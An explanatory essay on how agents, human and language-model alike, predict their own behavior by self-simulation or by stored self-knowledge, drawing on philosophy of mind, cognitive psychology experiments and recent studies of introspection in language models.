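# Self-simulation and abstract self-models: two ways agents predict their own behavior

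## Two ways to predict what you would do

Self-prediction is an agent's answer to a question about its own behavior, such as whether it would take a certain bet or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Psychologists study it in people, and AI researchers study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that tests of behavior cover only a small fraction of the settings in which a model may end up working. This gives researchers a practical reason to ask the model what it would do.

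An agent can predict its own behavior in two ways. In self-simulation, it runs its decision process on the imagined case and takes the result as its prediction. It can also consult an abstract self-model, a compact store of general facts about itself such as "I avoid risk", without running the process. The prediction alone seldom shows which method the agent used.

### One bet, answered twice

Suppose someone offers Ana a coin flip that pays her $150 on heads and costs her $100 on tails. Ana decides about bets by counting each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars won, though she may or may not be able to put this rule into words. When she is offered the real bet, the $100 loss counts as 200, so she weighs half of 150, which is 75, against half of 200, which is 100, and turns the bet down.

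Now a friend merely asks her, "Would you take the gamble?" If Ana simulates, she imagines the coin in front of her and goes through the same weighing. It comes out at 75 against 100, so she finds herself leaning toward no and reports that. If she uses her abstract self-model, she classifies the question as one about a risky bet, recalls that she is cautious, and says no without doing the weighing.

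If the prize rises to $250, the two routes lead to different predictions. Ana would now be comparing 125 with 100, so she would accept the bet. If she simulates the decision, she will predict this correctly, because the simulation uses the same process as the decision itself. If she relies on the stored fact that she is a cautious person, she will still predict that she would decline, because the bet is still risky.

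Simulation can also be the less accurate method. When Ana only imagines losing $100, the loss may feel remote, and she may count each lost dollar only once. For the original bet, she would then weigh 75 against 50 and confidently predict that she would accept. That prediction is wrong, and the stored fact "I'm cautious" gives the right answer. How well a simulation predicts depends on how closely the imagined case matches the real one, while a stored fact has to fit the particular case.

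### The target of a self-prediction

An agent's policy is the rule or process, explicit or not, that turns a situation into an action. Ana's double counting of losses is part of her policy. Her object-level behavior is what she does when she gets the offer. Her self-prediction is correct if it matches that behavior.

Here π is the policy, s is the situation and π(s) is what the policy produces there. Questions about behavior are usually about some property f of that output, such as whether it is a yes or whether it is polite, so the correct answer is f(π(s)). This shortens the notation in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model as "f-introspective" if it can directly and accurately compute f(π(a|s), s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. One of the paper's examples of f is the second word of the model's reply. Probabilities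 matter because few agents are perfectly consistent. If Ana would take a given bet seven times in ten, the best self-prediction is "probably", and f can be the probability itself.

Self-simulation first computes π(s) and then applies f. We can write an abstract self-model's computation as g(m, d(s)), where m is the set of stored facts, d(s) is a rough description of the situation, and g is whatever inference leads from the two to an answer. This formula doesn't include the policy π, so the prediction takes little computation. The absence of π also explains Ana's mistake about the $250 prize, because "a risky bet" describes both bets equally well.

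Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make much the same distinction for language models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They contrast a model that internally computes the response it would give and then extracts the property in question with one that retrieves a stored fact about itself. Naphade and colleagues give "I am bad at names" as an everyday example of a stored fact.

Some questions are about many situations at once. The correct answer to "How often do you take bets?" is an average of f(π(s)) over a range of bets, where f is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. No single run of the policy contains that number. Blandfort and Pawar think further training can teach a language model to read out a property of one response, because that property is present in the computation that produces the response. For a rate across contexts, they think training can only install what they call a "declarative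 lookup". They offer this as an interpretation that fits their results, and did not look inside the models to check it.

### The rival explanation: knowing what agents are like

Ana's neighbor has never discussed money with her, but he could also predict that she would refuse the first bet, just by assuming that people dislike coin flips that might cost them $100. Knowledge of how people, or AI assistants, generally behave is a generic agent theory, and Ana can apply it to herself as easily as her neighbor can. Her answer would be correct and begin with the word "I", but it would contain no information specific to her.

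In the notation above, a generic agent theory used this way is again g(m, d(s)), except that the facts in m are about agents of that kind. Such a theory can also be more detailed than a list of tendencies. A neighbor who believes that people typically count losses double can apply that rule to both bets and predict both choices correctly. So an answer that tracks the stakes is not yet evidence that Ana ran her own policy, since she may have applied a rule she believes holds for people in general.

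This explanation deserves to be taken seriously for language models, because their training text includes a great deal about how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models they tested have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". A smaller experiment, by Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, shows how such general knowledge can be mistaken for introspection. Earlier work had treated a model's correct report of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, as a modest form of introspection. Song and colleagues told four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, a neutral or a crazy sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual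 one, whatever the real setting, because they were applying general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like. They judged their own sentences no more accurately than another model did, and neither beat chance.

### Privileged access

The writer in that experiment lacked privileged access, which is information about an agent that the agent can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behavior. Song and colleagues add that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. They use a thermometer example to show what this excludes. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person then correctly reports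 whether they have a fever, but anyone in the room could have read the same number.

The usual test is cross-prediction, in which a second agent gets the same evidence and predicts the first agent's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains the logic for models trained to predict themselves. Such a model could rely only on what its training examples teach about its behavior, or it could also use internal information. A second model trained on the same examples can use only the examples, so if the self-predictor is more accurate, that suggests it has privileged access. Some training experiments have found this advantage and others have not.

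Neither result settles whether an agent simulates itself. A lead counts against generic agent theory, but a fact stored where only the agent can use it would also produce one. A tie does not rule out self-simulation, since an outsider that closely resembles the agent can run nearly the same policy and predict nearly as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the leads found so far to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and holds that the results don't require explicit awareness of its own processing. Singh and colleagues agree that self-simulation would give a model privileged access without any representation of its own states as such. Researchers can therefore study how a model predicts itself without settling whether it introspects in the more demanding sense of being explicitly aware of its own states.

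### Between a trait and a policy

The two ways are ends of a continuum. Ana could predict her choices from a simple fact about herself, such as "I avoid risk." A more detailed fact, such as "I avoid bets that could cost me $100, unless the prize is more than twice the loss," is more accurate and covers both of her coin flips. As she adds conditions, her stored facts approach a complete table of what she would do in each situation. Looking up a situation in the complete table would give the same answer as running her policy.

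In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether a text about one model lets a different model reproduce its choices. This is relevant to self-prediction but does not test it directly. Ten models answered 110 two-option questions on topics such as ethics and AI governance, and the researchers scored the match between two sets of choices from 0 to 1. A model matched a fresh run of itself at 0.979 and an unrelated model at about 0.89. Giving a second model the first one's description of itself, at lengths from 100 to 2,000 words, did not improve the match on average, but giving it a plain list of the first model's answers raised the match to between 0.955 and 0.960.

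But that list contained the answers to the test questions. Lists of answers to other questions produced no gain on average, though models changed their choice on many of those questions when the options were swapped. A table of conditional facts stands in for a policy in the cases it lists, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to help with other cases.

Compact descriptions did work in one case, where the researchers gave a model an explicit statement of preferences, about 150 words long, to act on. The self-description the model then wrote moved other models toward its choices by 0.185, almost as far as the original statement did (0.198). Perhaps a short self-model is enough when the policy itself is short. But the model could see the statement as it wrote, which made the task much easier than if it had needed to find out its own preferences.

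Agents can also combine the two methods. Ana could use simulation to estimate one of her traits, for example by imagining twenty different bets, noticing that she accepts six, and concluding that she is fairly cautious. Or she could simulate a simplified version of herself. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) argue in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* that people do this when they pretend not to know something. The process runs forward from a situation to an action, as a simulation does, but it uses a simplified model of the person's decision-making.

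### Simulation inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each round of this computation is a forward pass, which runs the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and they stay fixed from one pass to the next. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on a chosen set of examples. For a language model, s is the text so far, and the weights and the method of picking tokens together determine π.

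Researchers have several tools for looking inside a forward pass. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a review is favorable, from the activations. The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer's activations as if they were the model's output. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see what they cause.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer, so a language model can simulate itself in two ways. For example, if a model is asked what the second word of its reply to some question would be, it can write the reply and then report the second word. This is written-out simulation. In latent simulation, the model answers without writing anything first, so any computation of the reply has to happen in its activations before the answer appears.

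Latent simulation is the harder and more contested of the two methods. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) contrasts language models with universal Turing machines, abstract computers that can run any Turing machine, including themselves, from its description. A language model cannot run itself this way on its own, so it has to rely on internal estimates of its behavior.

Software around the model can supply the missing ability, as Christian and Mazor (2026) showed in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked two models to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and to answer as they would have if they had not known the person's race and gender. When the models had to work this out internally, their answers were further from their true "blind" answers than when they had no such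 instruction. The researchers then gave each model the reply of a fresh copy of itself that had seen the case without those details. The models mostly adopted this reply, which brought their answers much closer to the blind ones.

Calling a copy is the most reliable form of self-simulation because it runs the real policy on the real input. But it is poor evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues note that if a model answers a question about itself by generating text and inspecting it, a third party can prompt the same model and inspect the result just as well.

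Researchers use the term "self-simulation" inconsistently. Naphade and colleagues use "self-simulate" only for simulation that a model writes out, and they forbid chain of thought in their tests to prevent it. Singh and colleagues use the word for an internal computation. Christian and Mazor use it for a model's internal attempt to simulate itself, and they use "literal" self-simulation for cases where the model calls a copy of itself. A finding that a model succeeded "without self-simulation" may therefore mean only that the model wrote nothing down first, and latent simulation could still explain its success.

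## How people simulate their own actions

Philosophers developed the idea of self-simulation mainly to explain how people understand one another. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each argued that we predict other people by using our own minds as models of theirs. This view is called simulation theory, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of it. It extends easily to self-prediction, where it needs one fewer assumption because someone predicting her own choice necessarily has the right decision system.

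### Deciding without acting

*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives an example of how the process should work. Frank is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. His decision system uses this desire and belief to produce a decision to enter, and he walks in.

Suppose Ana is at home and not thirsty, and someone asks what she would do outside that café if she wanted a beer. She imagines having the desire and the belief, and feeds these pretend inputs into the system that makes her real decisions, which produces a pretend decision to go in. The system is running "off-line", meaning its output doesn't lead to action, so Ana stays at home and reports the pretend decision as her prediction.

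Ana would have to replace her desires and beliefs with Frank's to predict him this way, and assume that his decision system works like hers. She can predict herself by changing only the situation and keeping nearly everything else the same. But she still has to add to the simulation whatever the real situation would make her feel or want, including a thirst she doesn't feel now.

Simulation theorists disagree about what makes a mental process a simulation. The encyclopedia entry adopts a definition that requires the imagined state to resemble the real one and to come from the mechanism that normally produces the real one. In one example, an invented character called Rosanna knows so much about vision that she can produce a mental picture of a yellow banana by reasoning alone. Even if her picture is perfect, it isn't a simulation of seeing, because her visual system didn't produce it. By the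 same standard, a person who works out her own choice from a detailed theory of herself is not simulating, however accurate the theory is.

There is good evidence that people visualize things using the same mechanism they use to see. Visualizing activates some of the brain areas involved in seeing, and some patients with brain damage who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. There is little direct evidence of similar reuse for imagined beliefs. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, by Nichols, Stich and colleagues, calls the claim that people can take their decision system off-line "enormously controversial".

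### The rival account: a tacit theory of minds

The alternative is theory-theory, the view that people predict behavior from a stored body of information about how minds work. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, call this information "folk psychology" and compare it to the folk physics that lets people predict the path of a ball. Folk psychology may consist of strict laws or rough rules of thumb, and people may use it without being able to state it, as they do with the grammar of their own language. A person who applies folk psychology to herself is using a generic agent theory. If she adds facts about herself, she has an abstract self-model.

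The two sides agree about some cases. The psychologist Paul Harris asked how you would predict whether other English speakers will find a sentence grammatical. Presumably you read the sentence, notice whether it sounds right to you, and assume that others will agree. It would be odd to have a second copy of English grammar in your head just for predicting their judgments. Stich and Nichols accept that this is a kind of simulation, but point out that it only reveals what someone believes. They dispute the further claim that people simulate decisions.

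Goldman thought that everyday planning supported that claim. A driver whose friends haven't yet picked a restaurant can work out which route he would take to restaurant A. In Goldman's view, the driver pretends to have the goal of getting there and lets his decision system choose. Stich and Nichols reply that the driver may be using a tacit theory to predict what he would do, or may just be looking for the best route, as an engineer looks for the best way to build a bridge. They add that a mistaken theory would readily explain why people sometimes don't do what they had planned.

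To separate the accounts, Stich and Nichols looked for cases where people are ignorant of psychology. Someone who relies on folk psychology will mispredict behavior wherever it is false or incomplete, but these flaws shouldn't affect someone who runs her own decision system, because she doesn't consult folk psychology. Stich and Nichols call an ability "cognitively penetrable" if a person's knowledge or ignorance of the subject affects how well she performs. They argue that if false beliefs about psychology lead people to mispredict behavior, people are not simulating.

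### Tilting a glass of imaginary water

The best-known evidence that imagined action can be more accurate than explicit belief comes from a physics puzzle. Two glasses are equally tall and filled with water to the same level, but one is wider. If you tilt both, will they spill at the same angle?

If two straight-sided glasses are filled to the same distance below the rim, the narrower one has to tilt farther before it spills. The water's surface stays level as the glass turns, so in a glass of width w with the water a distance d below the rim, the water reaches the lip at the angle θ for which tan θ = 2d/w, provided the water still covers the whole base. If the water starts 3 centimeters below the rim, a glass 6 centimeters wide spills at 45 degrees and a glass 10 centimeters wide spills at about 31.

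*Inferences through imagined actions* (Schwartz and Black, 1999) reports five experiments on this puzzle, and *Representational Permeability and Physical Imagery* (Schwartz, 1997) summarizes the main contrast. Most people answer the explicit question incorrectly. In the other version, people hold an empty glass with a black line on it and imagine water up to the line. They close their eyes and tilt the glass until the imagined water just reaches the lip, then do the same with the other glass. This time they correctly tilt the narrow glass farther.

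People who only imagined tilting the glasses arrived at the same angles as people who really tilted them, so the answer can't come from the hand's movement. But real sensations do affect the process. When the glasses had weighted bottoms, people stopped tilting too early, apparently because the growing pull on the hand made the imagined water seem to move faster.

Beliefs can also help or hurt the process. People who imagined molasses tilted the glass farther than people who imagined water, although they said afterward that both liquids should need the same tilt. Their knowledge of how molasses flows helped set up the imagined scene. But when people had to answer the explicit question before tilting, they got both the answer and the tilt wrong. Those who tilted first did it correctly, but still answered the question wrong afterward.

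In Schwartz's task, a false belief about the outcome spoiled a simulation that otherwise worked. This complicates Stich and Nichols's test, which assumes that false beliefs about what is being simulated don't affect the simulation. If simulating a decision works like simulating a tilted glass, a person who starts with a firm theory of what she would do may spoil her simulation in the same way. Her mistake would then look like evidence that she had never simulated the decision.

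It is unclear how much the glasses experiments reveal about self-prediction. Nichols and colleagues distinguish off-line simulation from "information-based" simulation, such as a computer model that uses equations for wind and moisture to predict when a forest fire will reach the nearest town. People in the experiments may be running a mental model of liquids, built up over years of pouring drinks, and hardly anyone denies that people can do this. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* fits this reading, since it attributes the contrast between good and bad physical intuition to the use of different systems of knowledge for different tasks. The experiments show that imagining an action can draw on knowledge a person can't state, but that knowledge is about water, and a person's knowledge of her own choices may not work the same way.

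Imagined actions also resemble real ones in how long they take. Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc (1989), in *The Timing of Mentally Represented Actions*, showed people a target, blindfolded them, and had them either walk to it or imagine walking to it. The real and imagined walks took nearly the same time. When people carried a 25-kilogram load, their real walks took no longer than before, but their imagined walks took about 30 percent longer. Perhaps they imagined the extra effort but not the extra push a real walker would give to keep up the pace, or perhaps they believed that loads slow people down and lengthened the imagined walk to match. We would expect the matching times without a load if people imagine a walk step by step, but the times with a load show that this kind of simulation can be wrong about the person's own body.

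### Building the situation from memory

A person simulating a choice she'll face next month has to imagine the occasion. Psychologists call this episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event in one's own future, with its time, place and circumstances. It depends on episodic memory, the memory for particular past experiences. *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence for this link. Recalling the past and imagining the future activate overlapping brain regions, including the hippocampus, and amnesic patients with damage to these regions struggle with both.

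Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that simulating the future is a key function of episodic memory. People can combine pieces of past experiences into an event that has never happened. To imagine the coin flip, Ana might combine her friend's kitchen table with the evening she lost a $100 bill. If she has never lost that much money, she has fewer relevant memories to draw on, and her decision system may get a poor imitation of the real situation.

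The further away an event is, the fewer such details people can imagine, and the more they rely on general knowledge, such as how much the event matters for their goals. A prediction about next year may therefore feel like an imagined scene but still depend a good deal on an abstract self-model. The feeling is also a poor guide to accuracy. Levine and colleagues note that imagining a future emotional event gives people a stronger sense of living through it than remembering a past one does, which makes predictions compelling whether they are right or wrong.

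### The lottery-ticket objection

Stich and Nichols took their main test case from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few days before a Super Bowl, Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers could choose their ticket, while others had to take the one she offered. When she later asked what they would sell their tickets back for, the buyers who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

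Stich and Nichols described this experiment to a group of students, who predicted no significant difference between the two prices. Harris and Goldman objected that the students had simulated the wrong situation. The students had heard about both groups of buyers, whereas each buyer knew only one condition. They also made their predictions within a minute or two of hearing about the sale, while the buyers had owned their tickets for days. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and, with Alan Leslie and David Klein, designed a better test.

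The first experiment reproduced the effect without the delay. Thirty people received a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward for judging whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Half chose their ticket from three, and half were given one. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked how much they would sell it for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, compared with $1.60 for those who had not.

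Then the researchers filmed an actor going through each version of the procedure and showed each film to a separate group of just under 40 observers. The observers predicted an average selling price of $7.82 for the film with a choice and $9.37 for the film without one. Some predictions were absurdly high. With those above $15 removed, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, a gap in the right direction but too small to be statistically significant. The same observers predicted the grammar judgments correctly 84 percent of the time, so most were probably paying attention.

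Nichols and colleagues argue that a simulation can fail only if the predictor's decision system differs from the other person's or receives the wrong inputs. Neither seemed likely here, because the observers came from the same population as the ticket holders and had watched the whole event on film. Theory-theorists can easily explain the failure by saying that folk psychology contains nothing about the effect of choosing a ticket.

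Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues replied in *Choice or No Choice* (1995). They ran four experiments under the conditions Nichols and colleagues had used but failed to reproduce the difference between the two groups of ticket holders. They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, and that researchers can't use an effect they don't understand to measure how well people simulate.

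Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) answered in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* that their argument doesn't require the effect to be easy to reproduce. Their own ticket holders showed it, and whatever caused it was presumably visible on the film. If people simulate, they should predict whatever happened, even when nobody knows why.

One weakness of this answer is that the person on the film was an actor, so there was no real selling price for the observers to get right. The researchers compared the observers' predictions with other people's selling prices, which is fair only if the film reproduced everything that influenced those people. Kühberger's results make that hard to check. The ticket experiments therefore count somewhat against simulation as an account of how we predict others, though less than Nichols and colleagues believed. We learn little from them about self-prediction,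 since no one had to predict their own price.

### Predicting one's own price

Nichols, Stich and Leslie also discuss an experiment in which people did predict themselves. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler used the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once you own it. They let students examine a mug with their university's logo. About half the students then imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts of money, from 25 cents to $10. Afterward every student received a mug and made the same choices for real.

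In one group, students predicted that they would trade the mug for $3.73 on average. Once they had it, they wanted $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46, so predicting may have lowered the price the others later asked for.

Here people were predicting their own behavior, so a difference between two decision systems can't explain their errors. The remaining explanation is that the inputs they imagined differed from the real ones. Nichols and colleagues find it implausible that people can't imagine something as simple as owning a mug they have just looked at. They ask why everyday predictions are right so often if imagination fails even in such a simple case.

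A student can easily imagine that she owns a mug, but she may not become attached to it until she actually has it. Her decision system would then run correctly but produce too low a price, because its input lacked the attachment. Ana's simulation of the coin flip went wrong in the same way when the imagined loss felt remote. Everyday predictions can still be right, because most outcomes don't depend on anything so hard to imagine.

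The mug experiment shows that people mispredict their own choices by a wide margin even minutes ahead, and that having the right decision system doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but it leaves open whether they used that system to make their predictions.

Stich and Nichols worry that simulation theorists can always blame a failed prediction on wrong inputs, because an imagined situation always differs from the real one. They ask their opponents to specify in advance which differences matter. They also cite a 1973 study in which Bierbrauer re-enacted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In Milgram's experiment, people followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were severe electric shocks. Bierbrauer's observers watched one person obey to the end, and in some conditions they played that person's part themselves. They still greatly underestimated how far others would go. It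 would be hard to give anyone much better inputs without putting them through the real experiment.

### The argument from error

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) generalizes such cases into an argument based on the pattern of people's mistakes. She compares predicting a person to predicting where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide. Someone who tests a scale model of the slide will make small errors in all directions. Many people who rely on intuition draw a path that keeps curving after the slide ends, because they hold a false theory of motion. Almost nobody draws a path that curves the other way. When people's errors consistently lean the way a false theory predicts, that suggests they are using the theory.

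Saxe finds this pattern in young children. In one experiment, a child and an adult saw a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. A bead went from the round dish into a bag, and only the child knew it was green. When asked what color the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds said red. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance would say the adult didn't know, and one who failed to set her own knowledge aside would say green. "Red" makes sense if the child believes that people who don't know something must get it wrong.

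Adults show the pattern too. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about equal responsibility for both kinds of event, but they expected their spouse to claim more responsibility for good events and less for bad ones. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias. In other settings, people make the opposite error and overestimate how rational others are.

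Saxe accepts that wrong inputs explain some systematic errors, such as the tendency to assume that others know what we know. But she argues that a simulation theorist must also explain why the inputs are wrong in one particular way, and she sees no such explanation for the red bead. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes this and offers other explanations for several of the adult and child examples.

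Most of Saxe's evidence concerns predictions about other people. When people predict their own behavior, simulation theorists can sometimes explain why the errors all go the same way, as she demands, without assuming that people hold a false theory. If imagining a mug never produces the attachment that comes with owning one, the predicted price will always be too low. The most direct evidence she cites about the self is from Daryl Bem, who observed in the 1960s that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions. Bem concluded that we don't need to assume people have private knowledge of their reasons. His reasoning resembles a cross-prediction test, but he compared explanations of past actions, and a person might explain an action from theory and still predict the next one by simulation.

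Saxe argues against pure simulation, in which a person runs her own mind without any beliefs about how it works. She allows that a hybrid could account for all the errors, with people using their theory of minds to choose the inputs and adjust the process, then letting the simulation run. Schwartz's molasses task has this structure, since beliefs about the liquid shape the scene before the imagined tilt begins. In self-prediction, Ana would have to decide how nervous to imagine herself before she could simulate the bet, perhaps by recalling that she is a cautious person.

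## How people use stored knowledge of their own traits

Ana can know that she is cautious without recalling anything cautious she has done. Psychologists explain this by distinguishing episodic memory, which supplies the details for imagined scenes, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Semantic memory also holds facts like "I'm cautious", which psychologists call trait summaries.

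A person can remember a summary of their past behavior after forgetting the experiences it came from. Suppose Ana has faced twenty bets and taken six. She could keep just two numbers, the total of 20 and the share she took, 0.30. If she takes the next bet, she adds (1 − 0.30)/21 to the old share and gets 0.33. In general, if m is the share after n bets, and x is 1 for a new bet she takes and 0 for one she refuses, the new share is m + (x − m)/(n + 1). Ana could forget all twenty-one bets and still know how often she takes one. People presumably don't keep exact tallies, but a rougher record would work the same way.

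Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus began testing a model of this kind in the late 1980s. In their model, people form a trait summary automatically once they have enough relevant experiences. Afterward they consult the summary without going back to the experiences, which stay in memory. On the rival view, someone asked "Are you kind?" searches her memory for kind and unkind acts and works out an answer on the spot. Both views can predict the same answer, so Klein and Loftus measured response times.

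### Three tasks with one trait word

Their method relies on priming, in which doing one task speeds up the next if both need the same information. A person sees a trait word such as "kind" and does two tasks in a row. In the describe task, she decides whether the word describes her. In the recall task, she remembers a specific occasion when she behaved kindly. In the define task, which serves as a comparison, she thinks of what the word means.

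If people judge their traits by searching their memory for past behavior, someone who has just done the describe task already has a kind act in mind, so she should finish the recall task faster than someone who has only defined the word. If she consulted a summary of her traits instead, she should be no faster.

Klein and Loftus found that people recalled an incident involving a trait no faster after judging whether the trait described them than after defining the word. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001) repeated the test in *Priming Exceptions* with 18 students and 96 traits. The students took 6.3 seconds to recall an incident after describing themselves and 6.0 seconds after defining the word, a difference well within chance. It didn't matter whether the trait fit them well, moderately or badly.

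Brown and Keenan objected to the define task. Someone defining "kind" might think of the time she looked after a neighbor's cat. Both tasks would then bring back memories, and neither would show an advantage. In *The functional independence of trait and behavioral self-knowledge* (1997), Klein, Babey and Sherman therefore had 19 students silently read the word instead of defining it. The students still recalled an incident no faster after describing themselves, and recalling an incident didn't help them describe themselves.

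To check whether their method could detect a difference, Klein and colleagues also tested a case where people shouldn't have a summary yet. They asked 16 students, about two months into their first term, whether traits described them at college or as they had been at home. The students made the college judgments faster after recalling an incident (2.6 seconds) than after only reading the trait word (3.3 seconds). For life at home, recalling an incident made no reliable difference. The researchers concluded that the students hadn't yet done enough at college to form summaries of themselves there, so they had to rely on particular memories.

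This result has another possible explanation. Earlier work had found that first-year students who can recall any incident mostly choose one from college, and such a memory would help more with a question about college than with one about home. The 2001 experiments are a clearer case because students judged their own mothers. When a trait fit their mother very well, describing her did not help them recall an incident any faster. When a trait fit her moderately, they recalled an incident in 6.2 seconds after describing her and 8.5 seconds after defining the word, presumably because they had seen too little of the behavior to have summarized it. The method can therefore detect when people search their memories, and it seldom detects such a search when they judge themselves.

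People are slowest to judge whether a trait describes them when it fits them moderately, but slowest to recall an incident in which they showed a trait when it fits them least. Klein and colleagues argued in 1997 that a single memory system can't produce this pattern, since whatever made one task harder should make the other harder too. They acknowledged that the argument doesn't identify the separate systems.

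These experiments were small, and the students pressed a key after recalling a memory but never said what it was, so the researchers had to trust that they had recalled one. In 2007 Sakaki argued that the claim of independence rested on questionable assumptions. The reply, *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge*, objects that Sakaki misread the claim, left out much of the evidence and used procedures that the claim's defenders had warned against.

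### Remembering the exceptions

A summary such as "I'm usually friendly" describes average behavior, but a person deciding what to do faces a particular situation. Klein and colleagues therefore proposed that people retrieve a summary together with memories of exceptions to it. They call this the scope hypothesis, because the exceptions limit the scope of the generalization. In their example, you remember your friend Ashley as usually calm, except when the conversation turns to abortion. That exception matters if you are planning a relaxed evening with political activists who disagree with her.

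The hypothesis predicts that someone who has just judged whether she is polite will find it easier to recall being rude. To test this, the researchers paired each trait with its opposite on some trials. Students recalled an incident of the opposite trait in 5.3 seconds after judging the first trait, compared with 6.8 seconds after defining it. After judging a trait, they also recalled opposite incidents a second faster than matching ones. When students were asked about their mothers, the effect appeared only for traits that described the mother very well. These were traits for which the students probably had a summary that contrary incidents could limit.

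If this is right, a person's self-model contains more than a list of adjectives. Klein and colleagues add that someone who notices a pattern in the exceptions may store it as an if-then rule. Ana could learn a conditional fact about her bets this way.

### Knowing your character without your past

Healthy people have both kinds of memory, so response times can only suggest which one they are using. Amnesia allows a more direct test. A patient known as K.C. permanently lost his episodic memories after a motorcycle accident in 1981. The psychologist Endel Tulving (1993) asked him twice to rate how well a list of traits described him, and asked his mother to rate him on the same traits. K.C.'s two sets of ratings agreed with each other 78 percent of the time and with his mother's 73 percent of the time.

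*Memory as Social Glue* describes how his accident also changed him from a thrill-seeking extrovert into a quiet, reserved person. His ratings of himself matched his mother's view of his new personality, not his old one. He couldn't have inferred his new personality from remembered incidents, since he remembered nothing he had done since the accident.

K.C.'s ratings might still have been different if his memories had been intact. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, could check this with W.J., an 18-year-old student who temporarily lost her memory after a fall. Five days later, they read her 24 words and asked her to connect each with an event from the past six months. She couldn't recall an event for any of them, while students without memory loss did so for 96 percent. She then rated herself on 80 traits as she had been since starting college,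 and again four weeks later, when her memories had returned.

W.J.'s ratings of herself with and without her memories correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. For two other students who rated themselves twice, the correlation was 0.78. Her ratings during the amnesia correlated with her boyfriend's ratings of her at 0.65, the same figure as for two other couples. She also accepted 19 traits with undesirable features, such as "boring", and rejected 8 desirable ones, so she wasn't simply choosing flattering words.

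W.J. could have been describing herself as she was in high school, which she partly remembered. Klein and colleagues had also asked her to rate her high school self, and those ratings correlated with her later college ratings at only 0.53, compared with 0.74 for her earlier college ratings. The difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly. W.J. therefore seems to have known something about her college self without remembering college, but much of her accuracy may have come from traits that hadn't changed.

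A dissociation, in which one ability survives while another is lost, shows that the surviving ability doesn't need the lost one. To show that remembering one's life doesn't depend on being able to judge one's own traits, Klein and colleagues would need someone who remembers her life perfectly well but can't judge her traits, and they knew of no such case. A single patient is also a weak basis for conclusions about everyone, because brain injuries differ and the losses are rarely complete. W.J. may have had a few relevant memories that the word test didn't bring out. Researchers have looked for a comparable dissociation in language models.

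The case of another patient, S.G., suggests that the two kinds of self-knowledge are not fully independent. He lost nearly all his personal memories after a cardiac arrest at 43, though he could still learn new things. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports that he was less certain about his traits than healthy men of his age. People usually remember a trait word better after judging whether it describes them than after judging whether it describes someone else, but S.G. didn't show this advantage. Perhaps a summary of one's traits can survive the loss of its supporting memories but becomes less firm.

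### Stored traits or quick simulations?

This evidence doesn't establish that amnesic patients consult stored traits, because they could be simulating instead. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, suggest that a patient asked whether he is independent may imagine having a problem, notice an inclination to solve it himself, and answer yes. He wouldn't need to picture a detailed scene, so he could do this without episodic memory. On this view, the trait judgment comes from a brief self-simulation, and the abstract self-model may play no part.

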